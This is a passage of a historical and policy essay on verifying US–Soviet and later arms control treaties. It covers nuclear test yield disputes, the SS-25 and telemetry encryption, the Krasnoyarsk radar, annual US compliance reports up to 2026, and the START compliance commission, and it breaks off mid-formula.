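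The 1977 correction brought tests that had looked like 300 kilotons into apparent compliance, and critics of the treaty thought Carter's officials had used it to explain away violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents it as a substitute for confronting the Soviets. But nine years before the treaty existed, the Alaskan test had shown that a correction was needed, and the panel's figure was, if anything, too small.

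Evernden and Marsh (1987) pointed out that seismologists outside the government could check the yield estimates, because the United States had published enough of its own yields to establish the relationship between seismic magnitude and yield in Nevada. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, close to 150 kilotons each. People who believed the Soviets were cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

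The OTA found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. Neither result proves cheating, because about half of all tests conducted exactly at a limit will have estimates slightly above it. Statistical studies, including an early one at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

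The dispute persisted inside the US government too. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, David Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, describes an even split among six agencies. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that the Soviets had probably broken the treaty, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. The disagreement was over the value of the bias correction, and Reagan broke the tie in favour of a "likely" violation.

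Some officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, as though the margin of error gave the Soviets room to cheat. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below, and the same chance of being estimated above 600. A government planning a series of illegal tests could not expect every one to be underestimated by that much. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency testified that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely.

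Van der Vink and Paine believe that the administration used the measurement problem to hold off a complete test ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But Hafemeister reached a similar view from inside the State Department, and the OTA's statistics do not depend on anyone's motives.

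### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted yield measured at the test site and favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which a crew lowers an electrical cable down a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface measure how fast it shortens. The speed of the shock wave, together with the properties of the rock, gives the yield.

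The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of two for seismology. The OTA thought that seismology could match this accuracy if the two countries calibrated their test sites. But near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also requires the tester's cooperation, so it cannot be used on a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that opponents of a complete test ban favoured it for this reason.

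Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They agreed on experiments to compare the methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode one device at its own site while the other's scientists measured the explosion. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to a statement from that day, the purpose was to make it easier to agree on effective verification of the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

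The Nevada result embarrassed the American hosts because CORRTEX put the explosion at around 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The US ambassador to the testing talks said that the yield was clearly below the threshold and that neither side had a problem with it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the distant seismic stations the Americans considered unreliable had measured 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield. Both readings were compatible with a lawful test, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could measure a true yield of 140 kilotons as anything from about 108 to 182.

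In September, American scientists measured the yield of a Soviet explosion on site at Semipalatinsk, the test site in Kazakhstan. They could then check the bias correction by comparing that yield with the explosion's seismic signal. Hafemeister writes that this vindicated the larger correction that Sykes and Jack Evernden had proposed, and that President Bush reversed the finding of a "likely" violation in 1990. But according to van der Vink and Paine, Bush's first compliance report still said that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the cap. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification in September 1990, after the two governments had negotiated new verification protocols.

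### Five per cent of what

SALT II allowed each side to flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. Either side might have passed off a new missile as an improved old one, so the negotiators defined what counted as new. A missile was new if it differed from an existing type by more than five per cent in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, which is roughly the weight it can carry towards a target. A different number of stages or type of propellant also made it new.

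The Soviets declared the SS-24 as their one new type. In February 1983 they began flight-testing another missile, the SS-25. They called it the RS-12M and presented it as a modernised RS-12, a 1960s missile that the Americans called the SS-13. Both governments accepted the five per cent rule but disagreed about the old missile used as the baseline.

Suppose the new missile can carry 1,000 kilograms. If the old one could carry 960, the increase is about four per cent and the new missile is a lawful modernisation. If the old one could carry only 900, the increase is eleven per cent and the new missile is illegal. A 60-kilogram difference in the estimate for the old missile therefore decides whether the new one is legal. The Soviets knew what the SS-13 could carry, while the Americans had to infer it from intelligence.

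The Reagan administration tried to avoid this problem by using another SALT II rule. On a single-warhead missile of an existing type, the re-entry vehicle (the part that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere) had to weigh at least half the throw-weight, so that the owner could not quickly add more warheads. The administration argued that the SS-25 was either an illegal second new type or, if one accepted the Soviet account, an existing type with an illegally light re-entry vehicle. But the finding about the re-entry vehicle rested on the only test for which the Americans had data.

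In 1984 the administration called the SS-25 a "probable" violation on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence, and a year later it called the missile a violation outright. The Soviets still denied that it was a new type, and in 1985 they told the commission they had deployed 18 launchers. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the agencies' proposed instructions for the commission's autumn session. Under these, the US delegation would repeat the finding, say that the violation was irreversible because nobody could erase what the Soviets had learned from the tests, reserve the right to respond, and "not pursue the matter further". Hafemeister records the SS-25 among the most clear-cut violations listed in a US government report of March 1993, so the Americans never accepted the Soviet baseline.

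Another dispute about the same provision had a much clearer answer. The Soviets complained that the United States was planning two new missiles, the MX and a small one nicknamed Midgetman. The Americans replied that SALT II limited flight-testing and deployment, not design, and that Midgetman would not fly before the treaty's expiry date at the end of 1985. The other side can usually detect a missile's first flight, and doesn't need to compare the missile with an older one to do so.

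### "Impede verification"

The encryption of telemetry from missile tests worsened the SS-25 dispute and was also disputed separately. SALT II banned this encryption only when it impeded verification, and the commission had no list of which data verification required.

The Soviets asked the United States to designate the channels it needed, and the Americans refused. The declassified instructions of 1985 do not include their reasons, but Soviet engineers would presumably have learned from an answer which signals American intelligence could intercept and use, and which channels they could encrypt without complaint.

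The American delegation asked the Soviets to stop encrypting altogether or return to their practices of June 1979, when the two leaders signed SALT II. American analysts had evaluated those practices before the treaty was signed, so the delegation could make the second request without naming any channel. But the Soviets had never promised to freeze their practices. The draft instructions described them as changing the rules in the middle of the game, and their ability to do so as "a major shortcoming of the Treaty".

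Even with a worded standard, the Americans found the Soviets in violation in 1984 and again in 1985, with more confidence than they had shown about nuclear tests. McClure's list put encryption on several new missiles at 95 to 100 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify a missile's throw-weight from the unencrypted data. But the Soviets could still say that they would leave the necessary channels unencrypted if somebody told them which ones those were.

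START, which the two countries signed in 1991, replaced the standard with a rule that each side transmit its telemetry unencrypted on nearly all missile flight tests and give the other side recordings. A side that objected to encryption no longer had to prove that a particular channel mattered for verification.

### What each form of rule left to argue about

Graybeal had told the senators in 1979 that vague language left the United States freer to object. The encryption dispute supports his claim, but it also shows that an objection may achieve little. To win the argument, the Americans would have had to explain what they needed to know and how they found it out. A compliance body could not have settled the dispute by measurement, because the standard depended on the monitoring country's needs. The phrase "tested in an ABM mode" had the same weakness until the commissioners tied part of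 it to the size and location of radars.

The 150-kiloton cap had a great advantage over this because each explosion had a true yield, which scientists from both countries could try to measure together without either government conceding a point of law. Once the governments wanted to do so, the first joint test came about a year after the meeting in Geneva. The cap did not specify how to correct yield estimates for geology, how many doubtful readings amounted to a violation, or which side should get the benefit of the doubt. The United States decided these questions for itself, and its cautious choice of correction did more to produce the accusations than anything in the treaty text.

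A numerical rule is therefore incomplete without an agreed way to measure and to treat error. If the rule compares a new system with an old one, it also needs the old system's figure. The negotiators could have prevented much of the SS-25 dispute by writing the SS-13's throw-weight into SALT II. But in 1979 the Soviets would have had to disclose that figure, and the Americans would have had to trust it or check it. A cap on training compute in FLOP would raise similar questions about how to count and which earlier model to use as the baseline.

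Flat bans avoid most of these arguments, but they rule out lawful uses along with suspicious ones. In 1979 both governments wanted to keep some test data private, and the word "impede" let them sign without deciding how much. By 1991 both were willing to give up nearly all of that privacy, so they could write the simpler rule.

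## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the dispute over the commission, 1981–1989

The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its own territory, facing outward. This should have been one of the easiest rules in the treaty to check, because satellites can photograph a radar's location and the direction it faces, and no yield estimate or baseline missile was needed. The Soviet Union broke the rule anyway and took six years to admit it.

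The rule was meant to give each side time to react. A country that wants to defend its whole territory against missiles needs large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them, and these radars take years to build. A radar on the border that faces outward can warn of an attack but, as Podvig and Woolf explain, it cannot track missiles that have already flown past it. The treaty allowed radars that track objects in space to be built anywhere, so whether a radar's location was legal also depended on its purpose.

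### Discovery and denial

American satellites found the radar in July 1983 at Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The CIA compared it with similar sites and estimated that the Soviets had been building it for two to two and a half years. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Siberia. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty, according to a secret government report described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (1985). The administration made the charge public in early 1984.

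The Soviets answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would include Krasnoyarsk. At the commission's spring 1985 session they added that nobody could find a violation until the radar was working. Accepting this would have made the rule nearly useless, because it was supposed to provide warning during the years of construction.

The radar's design contradicted the Soviet claim that it was for tracking objects in space. It matched four others that the CIA had identified as early-warning radars, and its antennas were tilted at an angle suited to detecting missiles as they came over the horizon. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* quotes a State Department official as saying that it was "neither the kind of radar they use for space tracking" nor in the right place, and reports that several outside specialists agreed.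 Many years later, a Soviet representative on the commission told Podvig that his delegation had to concede in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking space objects.

Some Soviet officials were more candid among themselves. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a December 1986 note in which Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, acknowledged that the radar violated the treaty. Six months earlier, the CIA had worked out that the Soviets built the radar there because they had a gap in their warning coverage and a site near existing transport links was cheaper than one in the far north-east.

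### A violation of doubtful military value

Some Americans thought the radar was the beginning of a nationwide missile defence. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan in 1988 that it would have about ten times the power of each radar the United States had once planned for such a system. They also argued that its inland site gave the Soviets at least six minutes less warning, which suggested that the radar was for directing a battle. The CIA's finding that the Soviets were saving money provides a less alarming explanation for the choice of site.

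Podvig and Woolf consider the radar unsuitable for directing interceptors and think it could have contributed little to a defence anyway. CIA officials did not entirely rule out such a use. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), the agency's Lawrence Gershwin told a congressional committee that the radar's tracking data could "feed an ABM system". But the radar was large, exposed and easy to destroy, so relying on it in a nuclear war would have made little sense.

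The radar therefore gave the Soviet Union little military advantage, but it gave the United States reason to doubt Soviet good faith. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research a defence of American territory that the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. Podvig and Woolf point out that the Soviet violation also helped the administration answer SDI's opponents.

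### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviets also complained about American early-warning radars. The United States had such radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England when it signed the ABM Treaty, and the treaty let it keep them. In 1983 the Air Force ordered a new phased-array radar for Thule and planned another for Fylingdales. Soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk in the commission, the Soviets objected that neither site was on the edge of American territory.

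The United States replied that it was modernising existing radars, which the treaty did not prohibit. The Soviets said these were new radars using a technology that the treaty specifically restricted. The Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed among themselves. Gerard Smith, the head of their delegation, thought both radars were probably violations, while Graybeal, the former commissioner, defended them. Podvig and Woolf find some technical merit in the Soviet complaint. The treaty did not clearly address replacing an old radar with a much more capable one at the same site, and the commission would have been a natural body to work out an agreed statement on that point.

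The Soviet leadership mostly used the complaint for bargaining. In October 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up the other two radars. Two years later, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) still recommended a version of this trade in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, with both sides mothballing their radars and dropping their claims. As a last resort, they suggested, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They thought the lesser American accusations, such as the one about mobile ABM radars, could go to the commission, but they evidently saw Krasnoyarsk as a matter for the two leaders.

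### The visit and the concession

In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take three members of Congress, some journalists and an American scientist to the radar. Hoffman reports that the party took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video without interference. The visitors concluded that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty. They doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, but largely agreed that it could not direct a missile defence. These findings were awkward for the Soviet government and for Americans who had described the radar as the core of a national defence.

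The following month, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing less than dismantlement. By July 1988 the Soviets were publicly offering to dismantle the radar if the Americans observed the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Victor Karpov, once the Soviet deputy on the commission and by then the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, explained the offer without mentioning Thule or Fylingdales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* (1988).

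That summer Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* (1988) gave Reagan both sides of the argument. Supporters said that if the administration would not call this a material breach, later governments would never act on less obvious cases. Opponents pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and said that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might look weak. Under both options, the United States would threaten to conclude no START treaty until the Soviets had resolved the matter.

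Karpov sought alternatives to demolition in August. He told William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, and suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space. The *Editorial Note* on these talks in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States* records the exchange. Karpov later asked whether the Americans would accept removing only the transmitting antenna, according to the *Memorandum for the Record* in the same series. Burns insisted on removing the whole installation.

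Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 and promised President Bush in a letter to take the radar down without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called it "a clear violation" of the treaty. The Soviets began dismantling the radar in the spring of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' 1987 paper. That paper does not admit a violation, but Katayev's note shows that the Central Committee's staff had recognised one a year earlier.

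Podvig and Woolf credit the commission with starting the discussion and helping the two sides agree on what the complaint was about, even though they disagreed over whether the radar was a violation. This seems right, though much of that shared understanding came from the rule itself, which concerned where the radar was and which way it faced. Nobody could seriously dispute those facts, and after the visit the public could see them too. The settlement came from Gorbachev's wish for further arms treaties and the American warning that START, and the Senate's consent to it, depended on resolving the radar issue, rather than from the commission.

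### The agenda for October 1985

The American delegation had little freedom to discuss the radar in the commission. In a decision document for the October 1985 session, which the CIA later released, the agencies agreed to recommend that the delegation repeat the president's finding, demand dismantlement and "avoid detailed technical discussions" of the supposed space-tracking role. The delegation should not renew an earlier offer to have experts discuss how the radar might serve manned space flight. If the Soviets brought nothing new, the commissioner could end the discussion for that session. The Americans thought they had proved their case, and more technical talk would have suggested that the question was still open.

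The agencies agreed on much less elsewhere. A covering note to the head of the CIA described the executive branch as "once again highly fractured" over its plans for the commission, as it had been for several years. The document covers some fifteen possible American complaints, and these are six of the disputed ones:

| Subject | In favour of raising it | Against | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
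| Throw-weight of a new submarine missile | Defense | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, CIA director, commissioner | It could expose intelligence methods |
| Possible deployment of the SS-16 missile | Defense | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner | Analysts were still evaluating new intelligence |
| Production and range of the Backfire bomber | Defense | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner | Recent intelligence did not support the charge of overproduction |
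| Fast reloading of ABM launchers | Defense, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner | The Soviets had not repeated it |
| Soviet conduct under the biological weapons convention | Defense, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner | It was outside the commission's mandate, or better suited to other channels |
| When a mobile missile launcher starts to count | State, commissioner | Defense, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency | It belonged in the new arms talks |

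Several of these reasons were sensible. The Soviets had promised to build no more than 30 Backfires a year, and the latest American estimate was 28, give or take several. The ABM Treaty prohibited "rapid" reload systems, but the US government had not decided what "rapid" meant. The State Department and the arms control agency feared that discussing the word with the Soviets first might do harm. The Defense Department answered that dropping the complaint would signal that a Soviet denial was enough to settle the matter.

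Defense wanted to press every accusation in the table but opposed asking the Soviets how to count mobile launchers. The Soviets had also proposed another way of dismantling the missile launchers on old submarines. State wanted to accept this in return for rules on bombers, which might settle a dispute over whether up to 30 aircraft were still bombers or had become tankers. Defense and the Joint Chiefs refused, because the procedure would help the Soviets convert the submarines to carry cruise missiles, and because they thought new SALT procedures might imply acceptance of Soviet violations. The commissioner wanted a wider set of interim procedures and an agreed count of weapons, partly to prevent similar disputes. This kind of work had taken up most of the commission's time in the 1970s.

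### Buried violations or a starved commission

Many Reagan officials thought that complaints taken to the commission were forgotten. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, called it an "Orwellian memory-hole" in 1985 and said that it had failed to resolve any significant compliance issue. Richard Perle, one of his assistant secretaries, said more narrowly in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985) that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, but "the problem is violations". The newspaper reported considerable support in the administration for scrapping the commission.

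Everard argues that the Reagan administration itself weakened the commission by failing to use it to resolve disputes while public allegations of cheating made useful discussion harder. He traces this to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group founded in 1976 that campaigned against SALT II. Reagan was a member, and many of its directors joined his administration.

The 1985 document mostly supports Everard, although the commission had plenty of American complaints to consider. The American delegation was not allowed to negotiate about most of them, and Washington had also decided to shorten the session. The commission could still get results when both governments negotiated. In June 1985 it produced a common understanding that restricted the operation of air-defence equipment during ABM tests. By the autumn the CIA's director had seen no further cases of the main activity the understanding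 covered, though two related kinds of activity continued.

Weinberger's charge does not fit Krasnoyarsk well, since the administration published its accusation within months of raising it in Geneva. Perle's charge is harder to answer, because the commission could not make the Soviets take the radar down. But public accusation did not work quickly either, and the Soviets were still denying the violation more than four years after the first American report. The INF Treaty, which Reagan signed in December 1987, included a similar body, the Special Verification Commission.

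## National compliance reports beside joint bodies, 1984–2026

The United States published its charge about Krasnoyarsk in January 1984, in a national compliance report that Congress had demanded. It has continued to publish such reports for four decades, alongside the work of whatever commission each treaty provides. Unlike a finding by a consultative commission, a national report does not need the accused party's consent.

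### How the report became a yearly duty

In 1982, Reagan appointed a senior group to examine Soviet compliance, and Congress then required him to report on the subject. According to the fact sheet McClure reprinted, the administration had already discussed every item with the Soviets, in the Standing Consultative Commission and through diplomats, but its main concerns had not been met.

In 1985 Congress made the report on Soviet compliance annual, and in 1994 it passed the law that still applies. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the president to report by 15 April each year on compliance by the United States and other countries. For each open question about another country, the report must cover the issue, efforts to resolve it with that country, any damage to American security, and possible remedies.

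Several later amendments made it harder for the executive branch to omit issues or report late. Since 1999 the law has required the report to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable, and to keep discussing the significant ones until they are resolved. Since 2015 the director of national intelligence has had to send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June if the president misses the April deadline.

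As a result, old suspicions remain in the reports. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) still has an entry for Burma. The department had no evidence that Burma broke the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but it remained concerned about past nuclear work it had described in 2011 and 2012.

The arms control agency prepared the report until 1999, when the State Department took over. One of the department's bureaus now leads the work, using facts from the intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence has to concur in the text, and so can, on paper, block a finding. The Defense and Energy Departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have only a right to be consulted.

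The defense secretary, however, can make a kind of appeal. Under the U.S. Code, a secretary who believes that the latest report omits or misdescribes a serious case can notify the president, who must refer it to the State Department for a review by several agencies. State then has 60 days to send Congress the result. This puts State in charge of reviewing its own report, but Congress does hear about the disagreement. In 1987, six agencies split evenly over Soviet nuclear tests, and Reagan settled the matter by choosing a side.

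### What the grades mean

In 1984 the administration found that the Soviets were "violating" some agreements, had "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty, had "probably" violated two SALT II provisions, and were "likely" to have violated the test limit. It is not clear how a probable violation was supposed to differ from a likely one. The current definitions are tidier:

| Wording | Meaning | What follows |
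|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | The US government has determined that a state broke a binding obligation | Possible remedies under international law |
| Compliance concern | There is reason to suspect a breach, but the facts or the law remain uncertain | More diplomacy and monitoring, with no determination |
| Non-adherence, or adherence concern | The same two judgments, applied to a promise that is not legally binding | Diplomacy, since there is no legal obligation to enforce |
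| Cannot certify | The president will not vouch for a state's compliance | No legal consequence for that state by itself |

The last phrase comes from the separate reports that the Senate required when it approved particular treaties, such as the yearly U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022). A president may be unable to certify compliance because of evidence of a breach, or because there is too little evidence either way.

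None of these grades requires the United States to leave a treaty, retaliate or take the case to a joint body. The firm duties are to Congress. Within 30 days of each annual report, the Treasury must identify people and companies that contributed to a country's non-compliance, with some countries exempt. If two consecutive reports list a country as breaking its non-proliferation commitments, the second must include an assessment of what the United States needs to do to compensate.

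Congress can also act on a finding. After the State Department determined in July 2014 that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, Congress quoted the finding in a law that December. The law gave the president 90 days to assess whether the breach was material and whether the United States should stay in the treaty, and required a briefing every six months until Russia complied.

### From "concerns" to an accusation against China

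China has signed but not ratified the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, and says it observes a moratorium on testing. In August 2019 the State Department expressed "concerns" about activity at China's test sites. It wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not conclude that China had violated its commitments, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, reports that the next year's summary used harder language about China, Iran and Russia.

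In April 2025 the department was still only "concerned" and reported no new issues in the unclassified text. On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban.

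So the grade changed in a speech, more than five years after the alleged test. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the 2025 report did not mention the test, and that it was unclear when officials had reached their conclusion. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials reinterpreted old data or had kept an existing finding in a classified annex.

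Nobody outside the US government has confirmed the charge. The test ban organisation's sensors recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said its system can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more and that these events were far too small for the data to show their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the area of the Lop Nur test site. The wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can produce a similar one.

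American officials say China hid its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, which muffle the shaking. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies study that found such cavities in hard rock reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, so the seismic record can't rule out the American account.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. It had some reason to suspect the timing, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis", and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before describing the Chinese test. By 17 February the US official responsible for arms control was saying that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*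 (2026). None of this makes the accusation false, but there was no compliance body to examine it, because the treaty's procedures for investigating small explosions will become available only when the treaty enters into force.

### What the 2025 report contains

A 2026 edition was due on 15 April, but none seems to have appeared, so the April 2025 report is probably still the newest. It covers events in 2024, under the Biden administration. The Trump administration noted in the introduction that its own approach to arms control would shape later assessments.

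The State Department found that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. It also found Syria in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a reactor destroyed in 2007, even though Bashar al-Assad had lost power in December 2024. It had a "concern" about China's military research on toxins, and lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated an older biological programme, which the department believes lasted until at least the late 1980s.

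Each entry has a section on efforts to resolve the matter, which often lists little. American and Iranian officials held no discussions on biological weapons in 2024. For China, the department cited a passage in the American statement to the annual conference of the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty rather than the biological one.

The unclassified text contains little evidence that an outsider could check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made the same complaint about the 2020 edition. The part on American conduct is even less informative. The law calls for a compilation of substantive questions raised about US compliance in the previous year. The department named none, and wrote that when other countries raised a "legitimate" concern, it reviewed the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance",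 a phrase that presumes the review's outcome.

### Counter-charges

The Soviet Union answered the first report by accusing the United States of violating the SALT agreements. When McClure put the American findings into the Congressional Record, he added a rebuttal of the Soviet accusations.

Russia's main counter-charge in 2026 concerned laboratories in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian Defence Ministry accused Ukraine of violating the Biological Weapons Convention with American support. The ministry cited material released in June by Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, who was investigating American funding of 120 foreign laboratories, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. Sputnik's *俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件* (2026) reports that in October a Russian diplomat repeated the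 charge in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, saying that the laboratories had developed components of biological weapons and might still be doing so.

The ministry said the American material showed where scientists had studied plague, anthrax and other pathogens. That falls well short of showing a weapons programme, because the convention permits such work for protective or other peaceful purposes. The State Department says its support for foreign laboratories helps countries detect and respond to disease.

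The American concern about Iran has a similar weakness. The State Department admits that it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted biological research from prohibited work, so it reports a "concern" rather than a violation, which is more careful than the Russian charge. The biological convention has no inspectorate that could settle either case. Both governments can therefore go on publishing their accusations for years with little risk that anyone will disprove them.

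### Whether publication helps

Supporters can fairly claim that these reports keep legislatures informed. In 1979, senators had to question witnesses in a secret hearing to learn about suspected Soviet breaches, but senators now receive a list of suspected breaches every year. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that the executive branch has also raised its concerns about New START in public annual reports that Congress required.

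The claim that reports give a joint body leverage is much weaker. The Soviets held out over Krasnoyarsk for more than five years after the 1984 report, and gave way when START was at stake. In the same report, the administration accused them of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 had existed. Yet in 2025, after four decades of published reports, the State Department still judged that Russia had absorbed the programme and not dismantled it.

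Smaller faults were easier to fix. The INF Treaty allowed the Soviets to carry missiles on their launchers only at repair or elimination sites, but they reported nearly 200 journeys with loaded launchers. Hafemeister records that they changed the practice after talks in the Special Verification Commission. For ten days in 1990, the Soviets stopped American inspectors from X-raying missiles leaving a factory, then relented when the Americans modified their procedures. Both governments wanted the treaty to work, so a public finding would probably have added little.

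Critics say that publication fixes positions and makes quiet correction harder. This is clearest for the accusing government. Once Reagan had found a "likely" violation of the nuclear test limit, better seismology was not enough to get the finding withdrawn. Hafemeister thinks that "the political shift from noncompliance to compliance" required measurements at the Soviet test site, and that these should not have been necessary. The American delegation's 1985 instructions on Krasnoyarsk gave it similarly little room to change its position.

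The effect of publication on the accused government is harder to judge. In the 1970s, governments made corrections in private over late dismantling and silo shelters, which suggests that secrecy helps. But governments tend to publish the disputes that private talks have failed to settle, so published disputes would look harder to resolve even if publication did no harm.

A government that corrects a fault may get little credit for it. The executive branch's March 1993 report to the Senate listed the loaded launchers and the X-ray dispute as violations, along with four other INF matters that Hafemeister attributes mostly to Soviet sloppiness. By Hafemeister's count, the report gave four pages to INF violations and a fifth of a page to compliance, although the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. The Senate had also asked how much the violations mattered militarily, but got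 almost no answer.

### Which comes first

American law requires officials to report efforts "made and contemplated" with the other state, but does not require them to make those efforts before publishing. The Reagan administration took Krasnoyarsk to the commission before publishing, although neither American law nor the commission's privacy rule required it to.

A treaty could, for example, require a party to take its complaint to the joint body and wait 90 days before publishing it. The accused party would have time to explain or correct the problem without losing face, but could not bury the complaint by stalling, as Weinberger feared would happen in the commission. Legislators could receive a confidential notice on the first day, though telling more people would make a leak more likely.

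Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A consultative commission could not penalise a party for publishing early, because that party would have to agree to the penalty. An executive council could refuse to hear the complaint, but if the complaint were true, refusing would mainly protect the violator.

Domestic law is more promising. Congress could require each annual report to state when officials took a question to the joint body, and to explain any case where they published first. This would add little to what Congress already requires, but it would bind only the United States. A government with no independent legislature would have little reason to observe the waiting period beyond its own wish to see the fault corrected.

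## The START Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, 1991–2009

Despite Weinberger and Perle's complaints about the Standing Consultative Commission, the United States agreed to a new commission with far more to do. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The two governments applied the commission's rules provisionally, so it could issue its first joint statement that December, three years before the treaty took effect. By the time START expired on 5 December 2009, the delegations had signed at least 56 numbered agreements.

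### The mandate

START limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads in total. Article XV tasked the commission with resolving compliance questions and agreeing on further measures to make the treaty work better. It could also change some technical provisions without a formal amendment.

The negotiators left it several questions that they had not settled themselves, including how to count the warheads on some future missiles. START attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. For a new type, the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* sets this at the largest number of re-entry vehicles that the owner had flight-tested on it. An owner might test a missile with two and later deploy it with six, so the treaty also set a minimum:

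minimum warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

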